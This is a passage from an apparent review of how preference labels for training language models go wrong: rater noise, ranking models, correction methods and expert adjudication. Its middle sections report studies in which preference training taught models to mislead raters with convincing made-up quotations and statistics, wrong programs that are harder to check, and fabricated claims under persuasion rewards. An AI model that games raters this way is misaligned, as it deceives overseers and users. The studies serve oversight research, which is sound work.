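Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model would keep its unanimous answers when challenged. They showed it documents that might support other answers and asked it to answer again. Depending on the dataset, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. Because it kept most of its wrong answers, the test can't replace the expert, but it could help her decide which groups to look at first.

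### Ranking several outputs at once

A developer can also skip the grouping and ask a rater to rank several outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. The usual model for rankings, which Lambert describes, is called Plackett-Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. For three outputs with scores r_A, r_B and r_C,

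P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r_A)/(exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_B)/(exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, this is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With only two outputs, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses two ways to train a reward model on rankings. One fits the model to the whole ranking at once. The other splits the ranking into pairs and fits the model to each pair separately, which the paper describes as the practice for language models at the time.

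The pairs in a ranking aren't independent, though. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the third pair adds no information. If three independent coin tosses decided the pairs, a quarter of the results would be cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but a ranking never contains a cycle. As with the three-picture questions, one mistake can also make several pairs wrong. If a confident tone misleads a rater into putting the worst of nine outputs first, eight pairs are wrong.

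*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an extreme example in which a requester puts many copies of the same two outputs into one ranking. Under the Plackett-Luce model, this would produce many independent comparisons, but the paper points out that a real person is unlikely to judge each copy independently.

The problem is worse for labels that come from groups. In the missed-dose example, six yes-or-no judgements determine the direction of all 900 preferences. A reward model trained as if these were 900 independent labels will be very overconfident.

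Ranking has the advantage of showing directly which output is better, and it can do so even when both are acceptable. But the rater has to be able to judge every output, and nobody could sensibly rank 60 long answers. The other outputs on the screen may also affect which differences she notices, as with the photographs of kitchens among beaches and forests.

### Experiments in which people compared groups

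Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, tried something close to the last two steps of the procedure with simulated robots. A person saw a map of the robot's positions with similar ones close together, drew loops around clusters and ranked them. The researchers turned each ranking into a preference for every pair of positions from different clusters. In one task, this matched the best result from ordinary comparisons after 1,800 seconds of labelling instead of 12,489. A program simulated the person in most of the experiments, including that one, but a few runs with a real person gave similar or better results.

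Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a similar idea with ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work. The participants taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right by comparing video clips, spending 21 minutes on pairs and 21 minutes on groups. An algorithm suggested the groups, and participants could move or remove clips. With groups, they produced 86.7% more preference labels on average, and 10.8% were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robots also learned better with groups in seven of the ten sessions, but the sample was too small for a statistically reliable difference. Participants found the group interface more useful but more tiring.

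The researchers first tried recording a preference for every possible pair between two groups, as in the missed-dose example, but the robots often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. They therefore used only as many pairs as the larger group had clips, so two groups of ten gave 10 labels instead of 100. In a simulation that gave each method the same number of labels, robots trained on groups chosen by an algorithm performed worse than robots trained on ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated user gave much better results than the algorithm's groups.

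Under that rule, the missed-dose example would yield about 90 labels instead of 900. At $16 a judgement, each label would cost just over a dollar, about the same as the cheaper human preference labels, but would be based on an expert's judgement.

Neither experiment tested the harder parts of the procedure. The participants compared clips of robots, not text, and anyone could see which robot had moved further to the right. They didn't need an expert to tell them which group was better, and a clip was unlikely to contain a serious mistake that they couldn't see. Crowd workers grouping medical answers or proofs would need an expert to say which group was better, and they could miss serious mistakes.

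## What happens when raters judge outputs they cannot check?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a language model's outputs before and after preference training. The researchers used Llama 2 for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder for programs. Both models are small and now old, with about 7 billion parameters each, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Because the researchers had a reference label for every output and the raters didn't, the experiment still shows what kind of mistakes the raters made.

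### Three minutes for a long passage

For each question, a rater saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so the raters could only search it for the relevant parts. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs.

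The raters had a financial reason to try, since a correct judgement about a question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Wen and colleagues had also dropped ten of the 45 people they first hired for the questions, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued.

Preference training needs a score for every output, and the researchers scored outputs in three ways. For the questions, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest reference tests, because students in a pilot had each written two or three simple tests.

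The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

| | Questions, first reward model | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

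Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, raters ended up wrong more often than chance.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort doesn't explain the result. A few gullible people can't explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the setting.

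Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and raters noticed the switch. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it made up were more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so the student raters relied more on the tests they wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the reference tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the reference tests and its mistake was easy to find.

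### How training creates systematic error

The false-positive rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong programs, of which 70 crash on simple inputs and 30 fail only on very large ones. Raters catch all the crashes and none of the other failures, so the false-positive rate is 30%. If training fixes half of the crashing programs, 65 wrong programs remain and the rate rises to 46%, although raters still accept the same 30 wrong programs.

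This doesn't explain Wen and colleagues' result. They calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and correctness hardly rose. The model still made mistakes after training, but raters missed more of them.

Preference training makes the outputs that raters accept more common and the ones they reject rarer, whether or not the raters are right. If all raters use the same shortcut, such as trusting an argument that contains statistics, training favours answers that contain statistics, even when they are wrong. Raters' mistakes may be scattered at first, but training can move the outputs towards the mistakes they share, without any intention to deceive.

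Adding raters would then make the majority vote more likely to accept wrong answers. Suppose 15 raters vote on each wrong answer to a question, and each accepts it independently at the average rate in the table's first column. After training, that rate rises from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the share of wrong answers that the majority accepts rises from 24% to 89%. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so these figures are only illustrative.

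The students' errors also weren't independent. Their verdicts on the programs correlated at 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If their errors had been independent given the truth, two students' verdicts would have correlated at only 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. Much of their agreement must have come from being right about the same programs and fooled by the same ones.

A developer who used raters' error rate from before training to correct later labels would also get wrong results, because training had changed the rate. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct outputs, correctness rose and the false-positive rate increased much less. So the problem came more from what the reward measured than from training itself.

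### How realistic was the training?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems they found in the experiment's code. The human raters had the whole passage, but the reward models had to score arguments without being given any of it. During training, the language model was given only the first part of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

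When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages in the Chatbot Arena setting and used the newer Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They then kept the newer model but went back to the missing and shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the effect in the original set-up is fragile. The program experiment had milder flaws. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and Chandna and colleagues expected the flaws to explain only part of its result.

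The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

Given the critique, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, where raters and reward models usually have the material they need. But its least realistic feature, a reward model that never sees the passage, resembles the case of unverifiable outputs, because a rater who can't check a proof can reward only how it looks. The shortened passages are harder to defend, because a current model can often find the right answer to a question that its raters can't check. If right answers also tend to sound better, training may improve correctness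 even with poor labels.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it isn't known whether the more accurate model's remaining mistakes would have been easier or harder to catch. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they question how strong the effect is when the labels come from hired raters.

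### What trained raters see and lay raters miss

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on a task where mistakes are less obvious than in a program. They collected about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. The model answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

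Both roles made the answers more soothing, but the friend also agreed more with the poster's account of events, such as who was to blame, and the therapist agreed less. The researchers call this agreement endorsement. It can be justified, since the poster may have been treated badly, but it can also strengthen a one-sided interpretation. For example, "he obviously doesn't respect you" endorses a judgment based on one person's account, while "that sounds painful" comforts the poster without endorsing anything.

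Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme checked 60 of the answers for three forms of endorsement. Ninety-four American adults without this training looked for the same forms, with about three people rating each answer. Where both trained raters had marked a form as present, the lay majority found it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). Where both had marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

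These people had read a description of endorsement and were looking for it, whereas raters giving normal preference labels are asked only which answer is better. When the same people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, the plain, friend and therapist answers averaged 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78, with no reliable difference between them. Preference labels based on such ratings would teach a model almost nothing about endorsement, and nothing about whether it was justified in a particular case.

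With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters weren't a firm standard either, since their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.40 on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on soothing. Lay raters hardly agreed with each other about endorsement, so many of their errors were probably random. A larger group might have found more endorsement, but it would still miss any cases that most people overlook.

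*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared crowd workers with experts on texts from political science. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a text presented climate change as a threat to international security. The researchers took 20 texts from each of two earlier studies. Half were texts on which 13 language models mostly agreed, and half were those on which the models were most divided. Five specialists with doctorates labelled the texts, two for one study and three for the other.

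| Agreement on yes/no labels | Models mostly agreed | Models were divided |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers with each other | 60% | 66% |
| Crowd workers with experts | 68% | 66% |

The texts in the first column had answers that experts could find but the crowd often missed, so hiring an expert would help. In the second column, the experts disagreed with each other, so one expert's label would be a weak reference.

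A requester couldn't have used the crowd's answers alone to tell the two groups of texts apart, since agreement was low in both columns. Across all 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues examined, though, crowd workers disagreed somewhat more on the texts that divided the models, so their disagreement was of some use. The exact percentages may not carry over to AI outputs, because people wrote these texts and the expert groups were very small.

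### Answers without a stable preference

Some raters have no opinion for an expert to correct. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such raters among people who had rated the same material more than once. In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and they sorted these cases by likely cause.

In 25 of these cases, the rater probably had no preference. One rater scored a chatbot's greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Such a greeting gives people little reason to like or dislike it, but the form required a number.

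In 14 cases, the person seems to have made up a preference on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. These scores partly reflect what the person values, but a small change in wording can change them. In another dataset, one rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a rewording of much the same request.

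Four cases looked like misreadings of the task. In one, a chatbot had repeated the user's message, and a rater gave this 47 points once and 1 point another time. In the remaining case, the rater seemed to have a real view that hadn't yet settled. The researchers assigned these causes by judgement and looked only at inconsistent answers, so the shares don't apply to preference labels in general.

These causes have different effects when answers are combined. In a comparison of two outputs, raters with no preference push the vote towards a tie, which weakens the result but doesn't reverse it. On a rating scale, they can also shift the average. If an output deserves a harm score of 90 and a rater picks numbers at random from 0 to 100, her ratings will average about 50, which makes her look lenient.

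This may partly explain why the inconsistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' harm ratings were more lenient than the others, and why removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A preference formed on the spot can do more damage, because people who read the same wording may all react to it the same way.

Removing inconsistent raters isn't necessarily an improvement. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether it leads to a better reward model, and it can't remove raters who consistently answer the wrong question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both could pass every consistency test. Clearer instructions can help. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one unclear task, chance-corrected agreement between their three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

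A rater who labels consistently can still be wrong about a fact. For example, a pharmacist who believes that doubling a missed dose is safe will make the same mistake each time, and other raters who share her belief will agree with her.

Language models show the same pattern. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models identify what was going wrong for students in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. The models' kappa with one another was between 0.76 and 0.78, but with the human reference labels it was only 0.52 to 0.60. The paper attributes the gap to mistakes the models share. Before the two human raters settled their differences, they had agreed with each other less than the models did, so some of the gap may also come from errors in the reference labels.

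### When experts disagree

Experts have trouble too when nobody knows the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model, three for each of 45 research questions. Four of the researchers scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

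To test whether a preference would hold up, Baig and colleagues compared it with the scores of the other pair of researchers, who hadn't taken part in the discussion. Their independence matters because two people who have just persuaded each other will agree whether or not they are right.

Before the discussions, agreement was 53%, barely above chance. Agreement across all the revised preferences was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Among strongly confident preferences, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, so only confidence and discussion together helped much. Some disagreements came from simple misreadings, which a conversation can fix. Others were about whether a technique would work.

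The researchers then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%. For many pairs, no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores that may come from different people. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

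The 77% therefore covers only choices that an expert found clear. Most comparisons didn't pass the filters, and experts' agreement on a typical comparison was close to chance.

Agreement also isn't the same as accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts are each right with probability a, independently of each other, then

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% would mean that each expert is right about 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% would mean about 80% accuracy, and 77% would mean about 87%. If so, the experts are better than their agreement suggests, and a vote among many of them would be useful. But the calculation fails if they share a mistaken belief about a technique, and nobody has carried out the proposed projects to see which ones succeed.

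Having experts write down their rules for others to follow may not fix this. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, adjusted a small language model to imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's account of her criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. However, the experts wrote these accounts after scoring the proposals, so they may have misremembered how they decided. A stronger model might also have made better use of the accounts.

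### Where preference labels are still sound

Ghafouri and colleagues think that ordinary preference labels work reasonably well when raters understand the question in the same way, they have stable views about it, and the form doesn't distort their answers. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and combining labels reduces it. Many everyday comparisons probably meet these conditions, especially those in which one output is clearly better.

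For questions of fact, raters also need to be able to check whatever makes one output better. Most people can tell which of two emails is more polite, which summary leaves out the main point of a paragraph they have just read, or whether a program crashes on startup. Preference labels are also sound for matters of taste, provided the developer wants to know what these raters like.

Raters can sometimes check one aspect of an output but not another. A patient can judge whether an explanation of a medicine is easy to follow but not whether the dose is right. If a developer asks her only which explanation is better, her label mixes a judgement she can make with one she can't. Asking about clarity alone would give a more reliable label, as long as nobody later treats it as evidence that the dose is right.

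Sometimes raters only need more time. The reference labels for Wen and colleagues' questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. The study's raters were also experienced readers and had the same passages, but they had only three minutes. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, a developer can buy only about a seventh as many labels for the same money. The slower labels are still worth buying when hurried raters are wrong more than half the time, because adding more of their votes will not produce the right answer.

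## What do preference-training methods assume about rater noise?

Any method that trains on preference labels has to assume something about how raters' choices relate to the quality of the outputs. If the assumption is right, the method can sometimes recover the truth from rather bad labels, but a correction based on a wrong assumption can make the labels worse. The simplest methods assume the same pattern of error for every rater, and later ones let errors vary with the rater, the question or the output.

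### One preference shared by everyone

The standard Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts raters' choices from the difference between two outputs' scores, makes the strongest assumption about rater noise. Liu and colleagues point out that it treats all raters as if they shared the same preferences and differed only by chance.

If 60% of raters choose a wrong answer about a medicine because it sounds confident, the formula can't treat their choice as an error. It scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

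The formula also gives poor estimates when raters click carelessly on easy comparisons. When one response is better by 5 points, the formula predicts that 99.3% of raters will choose it. If raters accidentally reverse one label in ten, only about 89% of the recorded labels favour the better response, and the estimated difference falls from 5 to 2.1.

### Labels reversed at a fixed rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for accidents of this kind. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the correction works for reward models too. It assumes that every label has the same probability ε (epsilon) of being reversed, and that ε is below 1/2. If L(recorded) is the usual penalty for the label in the data, and L(reversed) is the penalty if the label were the other way round, then

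corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)]/(1 − 2ε)

With the polite email scored at 2 and the curt one at 1, the penalty was 0.31 for a label favouring the polite email and 1.31 for one favouring the curt email. If raters prefer the polite email but 20% of labels are reversed, the average penalty is 0.51. The corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65, which average 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as with clean labels.

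This accuracy on average requires more labels when the labels are noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the trained model's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.4 that factor is 5, and because the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, matching the limit for noise-free labels takes 25 times as many. Real noise rates might be that high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, are noisy.

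The correction beat ordinary DPO in experiments where the researchers reversed labels themselves, so the errors matched its assumption. In practice ε is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But if the held-out labels come from the same raters, they contain the mistakes those raters share.

For those mistakes, the correction goes the wrong way. It treats a share g of labels in favour of one response as if the share were

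(g − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

If 70% of raters choose the wrong answer and the assumed flip rate ε is 0.2, the corrected share is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The correction always strengthens the majority, because it assumes the minority labels are accidents.

### A reliability score for each rater

A less restrictive assumption is that raters share a preference but follow it with different reliability. Liu and colleagues describe a version that adds a number β (beta) for each rater:

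P(rater j prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β_j(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses differ in score by 1, a rater with a β of 3 chooses the better one 95% of the time, a rater with a β of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0 is guessing. A single β per rater can't describe someone who judges emails well and proofs badly, so some later models let β vary with the type of prompt.

Like the Dawid-Skene model, the method must assume that raters are mostly better than chance, because flipping the sign of every β and every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

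Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability and the preferences together. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which can be A, B or a tie, and use the Dawid-Skene procedure to infer it. A rater's estimated chance of answering B when the truth is A, for example, is

(sum of P(truth is A) over the comparisons where she answered B)/(sum of P(truth is A) over all her comparisons)

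A rater's reliability is the average of her three probabilities of answering correctly. The method drops comparisons that it infers to be ties. It weights the remaining comparisons more heavily in training when reliable raters agree, though an evenly split vote still gets a weight of at least one half.

On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, this raised a small Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. A small Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with the same training method, though it rose with another. The share of comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%, so some of the benefit probably came from discarding doubtful labels. Removing the comparisons raters were least confident about helped less.

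These benchmarks use language models as judges. They measure whether the trained model gives more appealing answers, and offer little evidence that the method recovered the truth where raters couldn't. Some of the reliability scores are also hard to interpret, because HelpSteer2, the other dataset, doesn't identify its raters. The researchers instead treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one rater.

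Reliability here means agreement with the inferred answer, so raters who share a mistake can again get the best scores. Suppose four raters always choose the more confident response, which is the correct choice in 70 of 100 comparisons, and a fifth rater is always right. If the procedure starts from the majority vote, it rates the four at 100% and the fifth at 70%.

In the 30 comparisons where the confident response is wrong, a plain vote gives it 80% of the weight, and the estimated reliabilities raise this to 85%. The method's measure of consistency, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, rises from 0.28 to 0.39. The four raters' shared mistake therefore has more influence on training than it would if every rater counted equally.

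### Errors that depend on the question

Some comparisons are harder than others, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow for this by giving each one its own reversal rate:

recorded share for A = (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)

Here p is the true probability that a rater prefers A, and ε_x is the label flip rate for comparison x. A small model predicts the flip rate from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is, and how strongly the language model in training already favours one of them. Training ignores the label if the predicted rate is exactly 1/2, and pushes the language model towards the response the rater rejected if the rate is higher.

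This flexibility makes it much harder to know what the labels mean. If 70% of raters choose A, p could be 0.9 with a reversal rate of 0.25, or 0.1 with a reversal rate of 0.75. In the second case, raters actually prefer B. Xu and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that simple features predict the reversal rate, but that assumption could be wrong. They also attribute reversals mainly to outside causes such as distraction and tampering, which doesn't describe a rater who sincerely believes a persuasive wrong answer.

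Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, accept that noisy labels alone generally can't reveal a separate error rate for each item, and add a small set of clean labels. Their method is for ratings of single responses, such as likes, rather than comparisons. It uses two error rates for each response: μ (mu), the chance that a good response gets a bad rating, and ν (nu), the chance that a bad response gets a good one. With ratings coded as 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

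(recorded label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν)

The method estimates the two rates by adjusting them until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar responses. The rates must add up to less than 1, or equivalently, raters must approve good responses more often than bad ones.

In tests on three datasets, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and added errors to the rest. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 34% of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 10% when the method used a single error rate for all responses. Without correction, the reward model did worse than always guessing the average. Gains on the other two datasets were smaller.

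The clean labels helped, but they were just the dataset's own labels before the researchers added errors. If the same persuasive answers had misled the original raters, the method would have reproduced their mistake. To correct expert-level mistakes, a developer needs accurate labels on outputs that contain them.

### Errors that depend on persuasion or the rater's state

Errors may also depend on how convincing an output is. One simple way to write this is

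P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[(q_A − q_B) + w(m_A − m_B)]))

where q is an output's quality, m is its persuasiveness, and w is how much persuasiveness sways raters. Take a correct answer that is better by 1 on quality but worse by 2 on persuasiveness. If w is 1, only 27% of raters choose it. A reward model trained on their labels learns q + wm, and the labels themselves don't show how much of that score is quality.

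Training can then raise the score by making answers more persuasive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which small models earned a reward only for shifting a receiver's belief. In one set of runs against a stubborn receiver, made-up claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Ordinary raters reward accuracy when they notice it, so the effect should be weaker in normal preference training.

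Not all systematic errors grow like this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checkers, describes programming tests that wrongly passed some programs. These passes inflated the reward, but they didn't become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems didn't change. The review concludes that a systematic error acts much like random noise when the model can't learn to exploit it. A taste for confident language is probably easier to exploit, since a model can sound confident in almost any answer.

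Raters' own condition might also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately. If a share f of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress changes their probability of choosing A by δ (delta), then

recorded share for A = p + fδ

where p is now the share without stress. If stress affects 20% of labels and shifts those by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The shift stays the same however many labels the developer collects, even if the raters work independently.

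A shift of three points changes the score difference by only 0.12, but training can amplify it. When training penalises drift from the starting model, the usual formula for the best model multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The odds more than triple when λ is 0.1.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are all illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and the paper proposes tests for the effect in preference labels but reports no results yet.

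### Correcting for imperfect checking

Sometimes a developer only wants to know what share of a model's outputs is correct. Raters approve a share s of the correct outputs, called their sensitivity, and a share a of the wrong ones, which is their false-positive rate. If θ (theta) is the true share of correct outputs, then

approval rate = sθ + a(1 − θ)

and therefore

θ = (approval rate − a)/(s − a)

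*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to language models that judge other models' answers. The correction comes from medical screening, where doctors use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction works only if s and a describe the outputs being judged. Suppose s is 0.8, a is 0.4 and half of the outputs are correct. Training then raises a to 0.65 and changes nothing else. Wen and colleagues measured an increase of about this size for one of their reward models.

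| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy estimated with the old rates | 50% | 81% |
| Accuracy estimated with newly measured rates | 50% | 50% |
| Typical error of the new estimate | 5.6 points | 14.7 points |

The old correction shows a large improvement that never happened, and the mistake can't be detected from the 72.5% alone. An approval rate above 80% would have exposed the mistake by producing an accuracy above 100%.

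Remeasuring *a* corrects the estimate, but the result is less precise because the formula divides by *s* − *a*, which has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.15. Any error in the measured rates therefore has a much larger effect on the estimate. The last row of the table assumes reference labels for 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs, plus unlimited verdicts from raters. If an expert instead labelled 400 random outputs and the developer ignored the raters, the typical error would be only 2.5 points.

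Choi and colleagues found the same problem with AI judges. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge saved any human labels on a set of text questions, and none did on a set of questions with pictures. A judge can be accurate overall and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's text answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that approved every answer would have been correct about 81% of the time, because GPT-5.5 was right that often. Correcting for Claude Sonnet 5's errors would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

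### What expert labels on a random sample add

Agreement among raters can't show whether they are right, but an expert can find out by checking a random sample of the outputs. Chew and Williams (2026) build a method on this idea in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. In their method, software scores every item, raters label a random sample, and an adjudicator reviews a random part of that sample. The adjudicator's decision counts as the reference label.

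The method first predicts what the adjudicator would say, using the raters' labels and anything else known about the item. For each item she reviews,

corrected label = prediction + (adjudicator's label − prediction)/ρ

where ρ (rho) is the probability that she would review it. The other items in the sample keep their predictions.

For example, suppose raters have labelled 1,000 outputs and the outdated correction predicts that each is 81% likely to be correct. The adjudicator reviews a random 10% and finds that 50 of the 100 are correct, about 31 fewer than predicted. Each reviewed output stands for ten, so the method subtracts about 310 from the predicted total of 810, which gives an estimate of 500 correct outputs, or 50%.

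The method does not require a model of the raters' errors. Raters can be biased, copy each other or all be misled by the same answers, because the adjudicator's labels correct the prediction whatever caused the mistake. But the corrected labels are accurate only on average. In this example, a reviewed output gets a label of either 2.7 or −7.3, on a scale where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. The method is therefore useful for measuring raters' errors, but much less useful for deciding which of two particular outputs is better.

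The adjudicator can review a larger share of the outputs on which raters disagree, as long as she also reviews some on which they agree and the developer records each output's chance of being reviewed. For example, she might review half of the disagreements and 5% of the agreements, so that each reviewed agreement counts for 20 outputs. If she reviewed only disagreements, she would never see the mistakes that all the raters share.

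Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data in which hard items misled several raters at once. They estimated how strongly a characteristic of the items was related to the true label. The 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value with majority-vote labels, but contained it about 95% of the time with adjudicated labels. The raters' labels made the estimate more precise when raters were fairly good, but added almost no precision in the hardest setting, where raters were very noisy and the adjudicator reviewed few items. Outputs that raters can't verify are likely to resemble that setting.

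The method requires the adjudicator to be right. When the researchers reversed 5% of her decisions, more often for some kinds of item than others, the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time.

Random selection matters even when the expert checking the outputs is always right. Choi and colleagues calculate what one can conclude from the reviewed outputs alone. If an expert checks 100 of 1,000 outputs and 50 are correct, the accuracy of the whole set could be anything from 5% to 95%, because the other 900 could all be wrong or all be right. If she chose the 100 at random, the accuracy is very likely between 40% and 60%.

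### When nobody can adjudicate

Without an adjudicator, the developer has to estimate three unknowns, s, a and θ, from one approval rate. An approval rate of 72.5% is consistent with an accuracy of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.65, but also with an accuracy of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.4. If raters approve right and wrong outputs equally often, the approval rate is consistent with any accuracy. Asking more raters helps only if the developer assumes something about how their errors are related, and the developer can't fully test that assumption without reference labels.

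The developer could estimate s and a from similar questions with known answers. This assumes that raters make the same mistakes on both sets of questions, which is doubtful if the answers are known because the questions are easier.

A more cautious option is to report a range. If s is 0.8 and the false-positive rate a is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, an approval rate of 72.5% means an accuracy between 25% and 85%. Before training, an approval rate of 60% would have meant an accuracy of at most 60%, and a could not have been above 0.6. The two ranges overlap so much that the rise in approval doesn't show whether the model became more accurate or only more convincing.

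## Can partial knowledge or agreement between answers replace checking?

Someone who can't say which answer is right may still know that a particular answer is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial knowledge to estimate how often a model is right. Another method, peer prediction, scores each answer by how well it predicts other answers, without anyone judging whether it is right.

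### Ruling out one option

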